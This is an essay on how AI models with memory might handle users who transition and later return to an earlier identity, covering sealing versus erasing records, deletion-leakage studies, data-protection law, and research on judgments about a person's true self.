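Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote 200 questions that called for a neutral answer regardless of the user's beliefs or identity. The median failure rate on these questions was 97.8 percent, because the models tailored their answers to information about the user. If Peter's assistant still had a record of his unbelief and he asked how historians date the Gospels, it might slant the answer towards a sceptic without mentioning religion. He would have no reminder to object to and could not tell that the old record had influenced the answer.

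### What people lose by erasing

For *Design for Forgetting*, Sas and Whittaker interviewed 24 students in 2013 about what they did with photographs, messages and other possessions after a breakup. Many of the findings support erasure. Old pictures upset people, and old messages tempted them to get back in touch. One participant was glad to have deleted an ex-partner's phone number, because it removed the risk of getting drunk and ringing her to shout at her.

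In Lancaster University's *Designing better ways to let go of digital memories than delete*, Sas calls deletion "a crude binary process" and warns that people who delete everything at once may regret it later. Eighteen of the 24 students had broken up within the previous year, so the interviews could pick up early regret but would mostly have missed regret that comes after ten years. The comparison with assistants is also loose, since a photograph of a former partner can be irreplaceable but a stored pronoun is not.

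Facebook users who deleted an old profile to escape an old identity also lost things they wanted to keep. One man told Haimson and colleagues that he had lost the support of longtime friends because many never joined him on his new account. Another participant wanted a "rebirth" of the account that would clear the old posts and tags but keep the friends. People often want to remove an identity without losing what is attached to it, and deletion rarely allows that.

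Someone who goes back has more to lose from erasure, because the erased material becomes relevant again, as Nadia's plan for getting through parties does. If Jo's assistant had erased "Jonah" and everything connected with it in 2026, it would have no record of the testosterone and would be less help when she asks why she can no longer sing the parts she used to. She could explain it again, but she might have hoped she wouldn't need to.

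Erasure can also make the next change harder. Haimson and colleagues note that a gender transition may include pauses and regressions, and one of their participants complained that Facebook limited how often people could change their names. A system that deletes the previous identity at every change has no such limit, but a user who goes back and forth has to start again each time.

### How a seal would work

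Sealing is meant to prevent the reminders without losing the information. After Jo's transition, the system would move "Joanna" to a separate store like TEPA's archive, along with old summaries that contain the name, and keep the name out of new summaries. If Jo later asked what she had told the assistant about her schooldays, and those chats used the old name, the assistant could offer to open them for that one answer. If she said "call me Joanna again", the assistant would unseal the name and could offer to unseal the rest.

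A standing instruction such as "never call the user Joanna" is a poor substitute, because the model has to read the name in every chat to avoid it. Filtering all memories by relevance can stop the model from using helpful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues let through only memories that closely resembled the question, the rate at which irrelevant facts intruded fell from 50 percent of cases to zero, but the rate at which models failed to properly use a helpful memory rose from 20 percent to 97 percent. A seal can be much narrower, since it hides only the few records that the user or designer has chosen.

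People already do something similar with physical objects, such as when they leave a box of letters with a friend. Sas and Whittaker cite a classification of disposal that includes temporary relinquishment, as well as keeping things and giving them up permanently. Research on social media also supports giving people this kind of control. In *Social Media's Role During Identity Changes Related to Major Life Events*, Corvite, Zhang and Haimson (2022) found that being able to edit posts and control who sees them can make identity changes easier.

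The user has to trust that a sealed record will stay sealed. Jo can't check whether her old record is really stored separately. The company could change its policy, a court could order it to hand over the record, or a thief could copy it. Someone with her password could ask the assistant what name she used before. If exposure would put her in danger from her family or government, she may reasonably want the record erased.

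Checking the memory page would not settle her doubts. Jarin and colleagues compared what assistants showed users in visible memory with what they revealed when asked about each attribute. On average, the assistants revealed 21 percentage points more of the 83 attributes when asked than their visible memory contained. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude, while Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the attributes. These figures come from tests in which invented users mentioned details in passing without asking the assistant to remember them.

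An assistant's failure to mention a record is only weak evidence that the record is gone. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, altered a small open model so that it could exclude a chosen exchange from the internal memory it had built up during a conversation. The altered model revealed fewer deleted answers than one that was only told to forget. But a test could still distinguish some of the edited memories from memories that had never contained the exchange, because the exchange had already influenced how the model processed what came after it. Commercial assistants mostly store memories as text outside the model, so starting a new chat without the sealed text avoids this problem, unless later notes repeat what the sealed text contained.

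### How far deletion works

A user who distrusts seals may prefer to delete, but deletion has also proved unreliable. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues told five assistants about two invented users, deleted everything the controls allowed, and found that all five still revealed some of what they had been told.

| Assistant | Average leakage after full deletion |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.8% |
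| Replika | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 3.7% |
| Claude | 2.1% |

The kind of information that leaked matters as much as the amount. After deletion, ChatGPT still revealed that one user had come out, broken with their parents, and used drugs and alcohol. When users had mentioned details only in passing, life events leaked more than any other category, at 20 percent. Someone might delete this kind of information after a transition.

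The ranking is less certain than the overall finding. Copilot's leakage on direct questions was 23.8 percent when users mentioned details in passing, but 1.9 percent when the details came in text containing words such as "remember". There were only two invented users, so differences like this could be partly chance. The products may also have changed since July.

Asking an assistant in ordinary language to forget something may work even less well than using its deletion controls. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, along with models that reread the whole conversation, on 135 such requests. To pass, a system had to stop revealing the information it was asked to forget, even under pressure, while still remembering unrelated facts and learning new ones. No system passed more than 1.5 percent of requests, and most passed none. The standard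 is strict, since one wrong answer among many fails the request, and the systems are research and developer tools, not finished assistants. But scores on the separate parts of the test were also poor. Mem0, a widely used system, forgot the target information in only 8.5 percent of cases when it ran on a recent OpenAI model.

Some of these systems could not delete anything, so they stored the request to forget as one more message. If Jo had written "forget that I was ever called Joanna" to such a system, she would have added another copy of the name. Others deleted too much. LangMem, running on the same OpenAI model, lost facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address.

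Requests to replace one fact with another looked more successful at first. With the two stronger language models, every system gave the new value at least 62 percent of the time. But the old value often remained in memory and reappeared when the system was questioned. An assistant that correctly uses the name "Jonah" today may still have "Joanna" in its memory.

#### Copies in later messages

Erasing a fact is difficult partly because it spreads to other messages. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions living in Paris. The assistant's later replies draw on this, so anyone could still work out the city from them after the original message is deleted. In a test with 100 invented people, two small OpenAI models with memory still answered 96 and 98.5 percent of questions about facts that the user had asked them to remove. On another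 set of facts, one model answered slightly more questions after the request than before, perhaps because the request had repeated the fact.

Ohrimenko's solution tracks which earlier messages the model read when writing each reply. When the user deletes a message, the system also removes every reply that depended on it, and every reply that depended on those. This cut correct answers about the deleted facts to 2.5 percent, close to the 1 to 1.7 percent that models with no memory got by guessing. The models could still answer questions about almost everything else.

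This works well for a fact that the assistant rarely uses, but less well for a name. If the assistant read "Jonah" before writing every reply for two years, the method would delete two years of replies, including recipes and travel plans that have nothing to do with gender. Ohrimenko reduces the problem by showing the model only the few earlier messages most relevant to each question. A designer could also store the name separately and insert it only when a reply needs it.

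Ohrimenko also notes that the system doesn't have to destroy the messages, because marking them as removed would stop the model from reading them. The same technique could therefore be used to seal them. The test measured only whether the model could still answer, so its results apply equally to sealing and deletion, which would differ in whether anyone could bring the messages back.

### The same choice in law

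The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, has a counterpart to each of the three options. Article 17 lets people have personal data erased on several grounds, such as withdrawing the consent that an organisation relied on. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own, which keeps the record but puts it in context. Article 18 resembles sealing, since it lets people in certain situations require an organisation to keep storing their data but stop using it, with exceptions such as legal claims. One such situation is when the organisation was using the data unlawfully but the person does not want it erased.

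The right to correction covers only inaccurate data. "Current name: Jonah" became inaccurate when Jo went back to Joanna, so she could insist on a correction. The dated record of her 2024 request is still accurate, so she would have to rely on the right to erasure to remove it.

In *Deldits*, decided in March 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied the right to correction to records of gender. Hungary had granted asylum to an Iranian man because of his transgender identity but had registered him as female. The asylum authority refused to correct the entry because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery. The court ruled that the authority must correct inaccurate data about gender identity and may ask for reasonable evidence, but not proof of surgery. The entry had never matched the man's identity, so the ruling is a weaker guide to entries that were accurate when made but later went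 out of date.

A 2017 Belgian law made a change of registered gender irrevocable in principle, and anyone who wanted to change again had to show a family court that their circumstances were exceptional. In 2019 the Constitutional Court struck this rule down, finding that it discriminated without good reason against people whose gender identity is fluid.

Germany's Self-Determination Act, which took full effect in November 2024, allowed people to change back from the start. Adults can change their registered gender and first names by making a declaration at a registry office, and can make another after a year. Someone who goes back to an earlier gender entry also takes back the first names that went with it, so the state has to keep a record of those names. The act in effect seals the old entry, because it generally forbids others from disclosing a person's former name or gender entry without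 consent and allows fines for people who do so deliberately and cause harm.

The state keeps old names in its civil register because it must be able to connect a pension or a criminal conviction to the right person. An assistant mostly needs a former name for the user's own benefit, so it has a much weaker case for keeping one when the user objects, and no obvious reason to make anyone wait a year.

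### Putting numbers on the trade-off

The best option depends on the share of users who go back, as an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose 2,000 users make a transition and 5 percent of them, or 100, later go back. If the system keeps the old record, 10 percent of the 1,900 who don't go back, or 190 people, get an unwanted mention of it. If the system erases the record, nobody does, but the 100 who go back have lost their history.

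Keeping therefore does less total harm only if losing the history is at least 1.9 times as bad as an unwanted mention, since 190 ÷ 100 = 1.9. In general, if r is the share who return and m is the share of the others who get a mention, the break-even point is:

loss ÷ mention = m(1 − r) ÷ r

If half the users return, the figure falls to 0.1. Erasing would cause 1,000 losses and keeping would cause only 100 mentions, so keeping would be better even if a mention were almost ten times as bad as a loss.

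The same calculation can include sealing. Suppose the seal fails for 1 percent of users who don't return, and a fifth of those who do return never reopen the record, perhaps because they have forgotten it exists.

| Option | If 5% return | If 50% return |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 190 mentions | 100 mentions |
| Erase | 100 losses | 1,000 losses |
| Seal | 19 mentions, 20 losses | 10 mentions, 200 losses |

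At a 5 percent return rate, sealing does the least harm if a loss is between about 0.24 and 8.6 times as bad as a mention. That range is wide enough that a designer could choose sealing with only a rough idea of the ratio. At a 50 percent return rate, sealing is best only if the ratio is between about 0.01 and 0.45. Above 0.45, keeping the record in ordinary use does less harm, because so many people will want it back and some of them won't think to ask.

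Incomplete deletion weakens the case for erasing. If 2 percent of those who don't return still get a mention after deletion, erasing causes 38 mentions as well as 100 losses. At the 5 percent return rate, this lowers the break-even point between keeping and erasing from 1.9 to 1.52.

The calculation counts each person once, though a kept name could come up every week, and it ignores mentions that reach people before they return. It also treats every mention as equally bad, whether the assistant uses an old name in a private chat or puts it in an email to an employer. Designers can measure how often unwanted mentions happen, but they have to ask users how much those mentions hurt.

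### Defaults, and who can change them

These considerations support different defaults for different records:

| Record | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A former name or pronoun | Seal | A mention can hurt or expose the user, and a returning user may want the history back |
| A former religion, or a past period of unbelief | Seal | The user may want the history back, but it should not colour unrelated answers |
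| Favourite drinks of someone who has stopped drinking | Seal | A mention could be a temptation |
| A plan for staying sober, after a relapse | Keep | The user may need it again soon |
| A guess the user never confirmed, or another person's statement filed as the user's own | Erase | The user loses nothing they chose to share |

Nadia's plan and Jo's name are treated differently because both the likelihood of return and the risk of exposure differ. Relapse is common and often temporary, and offering to look at an old plan is unlikely to expose anyone, whereas a single mention of a former name can. There is no reliable detransition rate to put into the formula, but sealing is still a reasonable choice because, at low return rates, it comes out best over a wide range of values.

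A user's own choice should override any of these defaults. The calculation adds up harm across people, so the user who suffers an unwanted mention is usually not the one who benefits from having kept the record. A designer has only averages to go on, but Jo knows who reads her screen, how much the old name hurts, and what would happen if her employer saw it. People in the EU also have a legal right to erasure in many of these cases, and a company cannot override it on the grounds that its data suggest they may change their minds.

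Users can misjudge their future too, so Sas's warning about hasty deletion applies here. The assistant can say once that deletion is permanent and list what will be deleted, as it would for any other file. It shouldn't add "in case you go back", for the same reason it shouldn't write "for now" in a record. The system could also seal the record for two weeks before destroying it, as long as the user can skip the wait.

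A user who doesn't trust the seal but might want the record later could download a copy before erasing the original. Jo could then keep her history on a memory stick, where the company can't read it and the assistant can't bring it up. If she goes back, she can decide how much of it to share with the assistant.

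## Following the user's present claim without ruling on the true self

When Jo says "call me Joanna again", people who know her may disagree about what has happened. Her mother might think the real Joanna has come back, while a friend who met her in 2025 might think the real Jonah has gone into hiding. Both believe Jo has a true self beneath the changing names and behaviour, and each is sure they can recognise it. The assistant could side with one of them, or it could act on Jo's present claim, meaning what she now says about who she is, without judging which self is true.

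The second policy is easier to defend, partly because a verdict on someone's true self depends so heavily on who is giving it.

### What observers see in someone else's change

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked participants to imagine a stranger who had changed, then to judge whether the change reflected the stranger's true self. In their first study, 130 people were more likely to see the true self in changes for the better than in changes for the worse. In the second, with 201 people, participants' answers also varied with their politics.

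Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 American adults. In the first, each participant read twelve short stories in which someone became morally better, became morally worse, or changed in a neutral way, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs. Participants then chose whether the change came from the person's "true self", from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. About 65 percent chose the true self when the person overcame alcoholism, compared with about 35 percent when the person became an alcoholic.

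The second study used eight changes. Four fitted conservative values, such as an atheist becoming religious or a gay person becoming heterosexual. The others fitted liberal values, such as a sexist coming to treat men and women as equals. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each change was the person's true self emerging:

| Participants | Changes that fit liberal values | Changes that fit conservative values |
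|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

This split between liberals and conservatives was much larger in the replication (effect size 0.35) than in the original study (0.04).

Peter's mother and a friend from his unbelieving years could therefore agree on every fact about him and still disagree about which change showed the real Peter. The experiments don't prove that they would. The ratings are averages over four stories, with no separate figure for religion. Each story was only a few lines about an invented stranger, and none of the strangers went back. Peter's mother knows her son far better than the participants knew these strangers, though she also has more at stake.

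A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* reads such results more charitably, suggesting that an observer who knows little about another person's deepest values may reasonably guess that they resemble the observer's own. But Peter's mother and his friend would still guess differently, and an assistant that guessed this way would apply a single set of values to all its users. A language model trained on human writing may have learned to guess this way too, although these experiments tested only people.

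### Addiction and the "different person"

Families often describe addiction as turning someone into a different person. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (Earp, Skorburg and colleagues, 2019) examined this idea in six studies with 3,620 American participants. In the first, people read about Jim, who had either become addicted to drugs or recovered, and rated how much he had changed as a person, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The average rating was 74 for becoming addicted and 65 for recovering.

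That difference nearly disappeared in the second study, where the scores were 66.7 and 66.4. When the researchers reran the first study with more people, the scores were 70.9 and 67.4, a gap too small to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

The results were clearer when the stories described how the drug changed someone morally. In one study, 1,178 people rated how far each character had moved from their true self. Characters who started an illegal drug and became less responsible scored 81 out of 100, while those who stopped and became more responsible scored 27. In a later study, participants placed a character named Jim nearer his true self when he became a better person, whether the drug that improved him was a medicine or an illegal one.

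So when Nadia's sister says that the real Nadia is sober, she may be responding less to the alcohol than to a belief that it has made Nadia a worse sister. Other judgments about Nadia could also depend on the observer's moral views. The 2015 paper *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* describes earlier findings that people's own moral views affect whether they think someone is happy or has shown weakness of will.

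*Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015) found a similar asymmetry with the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his head. Half of the 140 participants read that a kind man became cruel, and half that a cruel man became kind. On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), the average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. Both averages are on the "same person" side of the midpoint, so the direction of change affected how sure people were more than what they concluded.

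Tobia also discusses the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which someone does go back. Charlie Gordon, who has an intellectual disability, becomes highly intelligent after an operation and then loses that intelligence. Critics have described the first change as the emergence of the real Charlie and the second as a kind of death, although he ends up much as he began. The example comes from fiction rather than an experiment, and Tobia adds that Charlie might see the changes differently. A Catholic and an atheist who read Peter's history this way would disagree only about which of his two changes was a kind of death.

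Researchers also dispute what people mean by "a different person". In *Nothing Personal*, Starmans and Bloom (2018) argue that many of these experiments confuse being similar with being the same individual. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated Tobia's experiment and got almost the same averages, 3.32 and 2.65. But when they asked how many people the story described, 92 to 93 percent answered "one". On this evidence, "he's a different person" is mostly a remark about character. De Freitas and colleagues (2018) replied to Starmans and Bloom that people treat moral goodness as the quality that defines a person, so they think someone who loses it is no longer the same individual.

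An assistant doesn't need to settle that dispute. Even someone who says Jo became a different person in 2024 would expect her medical history to follow her, and her years as Jonah belong in the same account as the rest of her life.

Users may judge themselves by the same standards. In a talk on changes in identity, Molouki (2015) reported that moral changes disrupted people's sense of their own continuity more than other changes did. Lee and Feldman's participants rated the goodness of their own true selves at 83 out of 100 and the average person's at 72. After a relapse, Nadia might say "this isn't me" for much the same reason her sister does. A policy of following her present claim therefore needs a justification that holds even if she is wrong about herself.

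### Communities with their own accounts

People often learn how to describe their true self from a community they join. Some Muslims call converts "reverts", because they believe that every child is born disposed to recognise God and that accepting Islam is therefore a return. Many Calvinists hold that a true believer cannot permanently fall away, so anyone who leaves for good never truly believed. Some former believers say they were always sceptics who were repeating what their parents had taught them.

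Some transgender people say they were always the gender they transitioned to, and some people who detransition say they never were. Others in both groups describe a real change or find the question unhelpful. Jo might have said "I was always a boy" in 2024 and "I was never a boy" in 2026. An assistant that endorsed the first statement would contradict itself by endorsing the second, but it could use the right name both times without endorsing either.

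Recovery groups disagree about whether addiction is part of the person. Many members of Alcoholics Anonymous see it as a lasting condition, while SMART Recovery, a secular alternative, discourages labels such as "alcoholic". Earp and colleagues quote one clinic that tells patients they can "reclaim their former self" and another that tells partners to expect "a completely different person" after recovery. According to The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium Special Issue on The Biology of Desire by Marc Lewis*, Lewis worries that people who see their brains as diseased take on an addict's identity, which gives them no way to imagine life without addiction.

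Pickard's *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2026) distinguishes being addicted from identifying as an addict. *Addiction, Identity, and Disempowerment*, a reply to her earlier work, describes her view that the identity can give a person's life purpose and structure. If so, some people will find the identity hard to give up even when they want to stop using the drug. An assistant would be taking one side or another of this disagreement if it told Nadia that her real self was sober or that she would always be an alcoholic.

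### Authority without perfect self-knowledge

Bettcher (2009), in *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority*, gives a reason to accept what people say about themselves that does not depend on their being right. If Nadia says she is sad, a friend normally takes her word for it, whereas if she says she is tall, the friend can look. Nadia's knowledge of her own mind does not fully explain this authority, because people misread their feelings, and a sister or a therapist sometimes reads them better. If Nadia's authority came only from accuracy, it would pass to her sister whenever her sister was the better judge.

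Bettcher gives an ethical explanation. When Nadia says what she feels, she takes responsibility for it and chooses to make it public. A person who announces a different answer on her behalf takes over something that was hers to do, even if the answer is correct.

According to Transgender Map's *Talia Mae Bettcher*, Bettcher holds that in trans communities "x is a woman" works like "x is sad", not like "x is tall". Such a claim answers the question of who someone really is. In a passage quoted in *Bedrock Gender*, Bettcher counts all of a person's beliefs, "true or false", among the facts that determine the answer. Jo could be mistaken about why she went back or how long it will last and still have the authority to say she is Joanna.

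This doesn't imply that Joanna was there all along. Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, notes that in later work Bettcher explicitly rejects the idea that a true identity exists before the person claims it.

Woollard defends a strong but not absolute version of this authority. A gender claim can fail, but other people almost never have the detailed personal information needed to tell when one has. Collecting it to check would usually be a serious breach of privacy, and presuming to judge better than the person making the claim would be disrespectful.

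An assistant with memory is unusual because it may already hold two years of personal details about the user. But Jo shared them to get help with injections and family arguments, not to have her gender assessed, and they include only what she chose to mention. If the assistant searched those chats for reasons to doubt her, it would be using what she confided against her.

Woollard also discusses an example from the philosopher Gus Turyn. Dana meets Chris, who is nonbinary, and says "they" all evening to avoid giving offence, while privately believing that Chris is a man. Turyn argues that something is wrong with this even though Dana's words are right. An assistant could do much the same by calling Jo "Joanna" while its memory contained the line "probably still a trans man, under family pressure". Whether or not an assistant has beliefs, that line could affect its answers, so the policy has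 to cover what the assistant stores as well as what it says.

*Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting* criticizes both approaches. It argues that accuracy-based accounts treat people as unrealistically reliable about themselves, and that the ethical account's duty is too strong because it forbids too much disagreement. It proposes a weaker right to recognition, which applies when a person's self-identification can be defended against challenges. That standard may suit a debate between people, but if an assistant applied it, Jo would have to win an argument with software before it used her name.

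Bettcher was writing about trans communities, where speakers use "woman" without implying anything about a person's genitals, so applying the argument to Peter and Nadia extends it. The argument fits "I'm Catholic" fairly well, since Peter is declaring a commitment and taking responsibility for it, but it fits "I'm sober" less well, because Nadia is partly reporting whether she has been drinking.

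### Whether the policy takes a side

Critics can object that following the present claim only looks neutral. Someone who thinks sex fixes gender will say the assistant was wrong to use "Jonah" in 2024, and someone who thinks Jo is a trans man worn down by his family will say it is wrong to use "Joanna" now. Religious communities often have their own rules about who belongs. Under Jewish law, for instance, claiming to be Jewish does not make someone a convert. An assistant that takes each user's word has rejected, at least for the purposes of conversation, the view that a person's body or community decides such things.

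The objection is partly right. Political philosophers distinguish neutrality of effect (helping no view more than another) from neutrality of justification (not using any of the disputed views as a reason). Neutrality of effect isn't possible here, because the assistant has to call Jo something. Neutrality of justification is more realistic, since the assistant says "Joanna" because she asked it to, which is also why it used to say "Jonah".

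That reason still depends on the view that Jo has more say over her name than her mother, her friends or her doctor. A designer should admit to holding this view and defend it on Bettcher's grounds. The view governs only how the assistant treats Jo, not what it tells people about the world. If a user who says she is Jewish asks whether an Orthodox court would recognise her conversion, the assistant should answer accurately, even if the answer is no.

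### Theories that would judge authenticity

Some philosophers offer tests of whether a desire or choice is really a person's own. Harry Frankfurt compared two people who are addicted to narcotics and want the drug. The unwilling addict also wants not to act on that desire, while the willing addict is content to act on it. On Frankfurt's account, a desire is fully someone's own when they identify with it, which means wanting it to be the desire that moves them to act. By this test, Nadia's drinking would express who she is only if she wanted her desire for a drink to be the one she acted on.

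Earp and colleagues tested whether ordinary people reason this way. In their last study, 636 participants read about a man named Jim, whose medication made him a morally better or worse person, and who either had or had not wanted that change beforehand. On average, they placed him 59 points out of 100 from his true self when he had wanted the change and 74 when he had not. Whether the change was morally good mattered more, with an average distance of 55 when he became better and 81 when he became worse.

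Frankfurt's theory is more respectful of the user than that, but it gives an assistant little reason to overrule anyone, because the main evidence of what Nadia endorses is what she says. If she writes "I'm drinking again and I hate it", she has reported both a desire to drink and her rejection of it, and the assistant should take both seriously.

It should also avoid choosing between them. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) reports a discussion of Mark Pierpont, an evangelical Christian who urged gay people to change while he remained attracted to men. The philosopher Joshua Knobe used the case to show that people's views of Pierpont's true self depend on which life they think is worth living. The critic Noah Millman replied that, from Pierpont's perspective, the real man is the one in conflict, because both the desire and the resistance come from him. Nadia could likewise say that wanting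 a drink and wanting to stop both come from her.

In Marya Schechtman's narrative theory, an action or trait belongs to a person to the extent that it fits the life story through which they understand themselves. The person must be able to explain parts of the story when asked, and the story must fit basic facts about the world. Peter could easily pass this test by explaining that he left the Church, learned something and came back. Jo might fail it in the week she changes her name, because she doesn't yet know how to explain what has happened. An assistant that waited for a coherent story would favour users who rarely change or who explain themselves well.

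Other theories focus on how a desire arose. John Christman, for example, asks whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if they reflected on how they came to have it. A faith that someone professes only because of threats could fail this test. To apply the test, though, an assistant would need to know how the user's desire arose and how they would react to that history, and old chats contain only fragments of this information.

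#### When the drink may be speaking

Theories like these raise a practical worry about compulsion. Suppose Nadia mentions late on a Friday that she has finished most of a bottle, then writes, "I was never an alcoholic. Put wine back in my recipes and delete all that sobriety stuff." A designer might want the assistant to ignore this on the grounds that it comes from the alcohol or from craving, not from her.

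Craving alone is a weak reason to ignore what a user says. Pickard, in *Craving for drugs*, argues against the popular image of craving as an irresistible force, drawing on science, philosophy and the testimony of people who use drugs. If Pickard is right, a person who craves a drink can still make decisions and speak for herself.

Intoxication is a better reason for caution, because alcohol impairs judgment for some hours whatever the person wants. How cautious the assistant should be then depends on whether Nadia could undo the result in the morning. She can reverse a change to her recipe settings in one sentence, so the assistant can make it, unless she asked in advance to be refused, which raises a separate question about promises. She couldn't recover two years of deleted records, so the assistant can suggest sealing them overnight and deleting them the next day if she still wants that.

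The same caution should apply to claims that a designer would welcome. If Nadia, equally drunk, wrote "I'm never drinking again", many designers would let the assistant record a new sobriety date. If the assistant discounted what she says while drunk only when it favours drinking, it would repeat the bias in the true-self experiments by treating the statements it approves of as the real Nadia's.

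### What a present claim settles

A user's present claim can concern how to address them, what they now want, and what is true of their past or their body. Designers who treat these as one question tend to doubt too much or accept too much.

A user's present claim is enough to decide how to address them. If Jo asks to be called "Joanna", no medical record or old chat could show that the assistant should call her something else.

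The user's present claim is the best evidence of what they want, but it isn't complete. People misjudge their own wishes, and a short request may reveal little about those wishes. "Call me Joanna" doesn't show that Jo wants to hear about reversing the effects of testosterone or wants fewer reminders about her trans friends' birthdays.

The claim does not settle facts about the past or the body, or decisions that belong to someone else:

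| Present claim | What the assistant can take from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm Joanna, and I'm a woman." | Her name, and how to describe her | Whether she still takes testosterone |
| "I'm Catholic again." | How to describe him, and that Catholic answers may suit him | Whether his parish will accept him as a godfather |
| "I'm sober, I only had two glasses." | That she considers herself sober | Whether she is safe to drive |
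| "I never really stopped believing." | How he now understands those years | What he told the assistant in February 2024 |

Mistakes in the third row are the most dangerous. "Sober" can describe an identity, a period without alcohol, or someone's blood alcohol level that evening. Nadia has authority over the first, is normally the best witness to the second, and may be a poor judge of the third. An assistant that has learned to accept what users say about themselves must not take their word on whether they can drive.

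Jo's case is a less urgent version of the problem. Testosterone raises haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. If she asks whether a haemoglobin result is normal, the answer may depend on how recently she took testosterone. The assistant should ask when she last took it, and can call her Joanna when asking. Schechtman's requirement that a life story fit the facts is useful here, because a user is free to reinterpret the past, but doing so doesn't change which drugs they took.

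### Returns made under pressure

Some people go back because somebody forces them to. Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *The Importance of Being Yourself for Transgender and Gender Non-Conforming People* (2026), an advocacy fact sheet, describes how dress codes, misgendering, denial of care and a lack of legal recognition pressure people to suppress or conceal who they are. Suppose Jo's father has told her to live as Joanna or move out. Her request to be called Joanna might then have nothing to do with how she sees herself, and an assistant that complied could seem to be helping her father.

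Refusing to call Jo "Joanna" would usually be worse for her. She may need the assistant to use that name because her father reads her screen. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint acts against their will but still wants the robber to take it. Likewise, Jo's request is poor evidence of how she sees herself because she made it under threat, but it can still be excellent evidence of what she wants the assistant to do. The assistant only needs to know what she wants in order to use the name.

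A dated record that she asked to be called Joanna is true even if her father was standing beside her as she typed. The sealed name "Jonah" remains available if she wants it later.

If the assistant only suspects coercion, it shouldn't investigate. Outside pressure was the main reason for detransition in some studies but not in others, so the assistant can't tell from a general rate whether anyone is forcing Jo. Asking "Is someone making you do this?" would show a willing user that the assistant doubts her, and it could endanger a user who is being forced if the wrong person saw the question.

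The assistant would also take a side if it asked about social pressure only when users go back. Some people who detransition say that social expectations had pushed them towards the gender they first transitioned to, and Peter might have left the Church partly because his friends laughed at it. Families and friends influence nearly everyone's identity, and most of that influence is much milder than a threat. If the assistant accepted Peter's departure without question, it has no good reason to question his return.

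The case is different if Jo says, "My dad's making me go by Joanna." She has then made two present claims, one about what to call her and one about why, and the assistant should believe both. It can offer to help her find support or somewhere safe to stay. It can also ask whether she wants "Joanna" everywhere or only where her father might look. Before saving the answer, it should check that she wants it saved, because her father could read "uses Jonah in private" on her memory page and learn what she is trying to hide.

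## Updating language and settings after a return

The assistant can take Peter's word that he is Catholic again and describe him that way, but it still has to decide what to do with the settings that have built up since 2024, such as a diary that treats Sunday mornings as free. It should acknowledge what he said and start using his current terms in the same reply. It can then look for records that depended on his previous identity and ask about the few that matter.

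### Acknowledging the return

The acknowledgement should be short and should neither congratulate the user nor express regret. "Welcome home" would please many returning Catholics, but it implies that Peter was lost in the meantime. "I'm sorry to hear that" would imply that Jo's return to Joanna is a setback. If the assistant congratulated her on becoming Jonah but only noted her return, she could tell that it was built to prefer the transition.

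A neutral reply can seem cold when the user is plainly happy or upset, so the assistant should respond to the feeling the user expresses, while letting the user judge whether the return is good or bad. If Peter writes that he cried with relief at Easter, the assistant can say that it's glad for him. If Nadia writes that she is drinking again and hates it, the assistant can say that this sounds hard and ask what would help.

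The assistant uses Jo's new name at once but doesn't introduce the word "detransition", which she hasn't used. It doesn't need to apologise for "Jonah", which was correct until then.

### Finding the records that depended on the old identity

Some records make sense only because of another record. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a memory system that tracks these connections and gives each record one of four states:

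| State | How the assistant treats the record |
|---|---|
| Active | Relies on it |
| Needs verification | Gives it less weight, because something it rests on has changed |
| Historical only | Uses it mainly for questions about the past |
| Superseded | Treats it as an old value that newer information has replaced |

Suppose Nadia's assistant has a record that she doesn't drink. It concluded from this that warnings about mixing medicines with alcohol didn't apply to her, so in March it told her that an antihistamine that causes drowsiness would be fine. When she says she is drinking most evenings, PACMI's rules would mark the record as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification, and the March answer as history. The text of all three stays in memory, but the assistant should no longer repeat the March answer.

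Wang and colleagues tested the system on 300 questions about 100 invented cases. It made 3 errors, and the next best method made 29. A method that rewrote old records correctly answered only 42 percent of the questions about the past, which adds to the case against overwriting. The evidence for tracing connections is weaker. Removing that step raised the errors from 3 to 11, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Each case had only six old memories, so the model usually received the affected records together with the news that changed them.

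The researchers also supplied the connections themselves, whereas a real assistant would have to record them. It could store a reason with every setting, but users would often rather not have the reason on file. A designer could instead link settings that the user requested in the same conversation, without storing why. Nadia's requests about recipes and restaurants would then be linked, so if she changed one, the assistant could find the other.

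Applied to the three users, the states might look like this:

| Record | State after the return | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Peter is free on Sunday mornings | Needs verification | Asks before booking anything at that time |
| Peter wants no Lenten recipes | Needs verification | Asks shortly before Lent, which begins on 10 February 2027 |
| Jo's email signature says "Jonah" | Needs verification | Asks before sending her next email |
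| Jo has a reminder to inject testosterone | Active | Leaves it running until she changes it |
| Nadia wants no wine in recipes | Needs verification | Keeps following it, and asks if she requests a dish that needs wine |
| Nadia gets a message on her 1,000th sober day | Historical only | Cancels the message |

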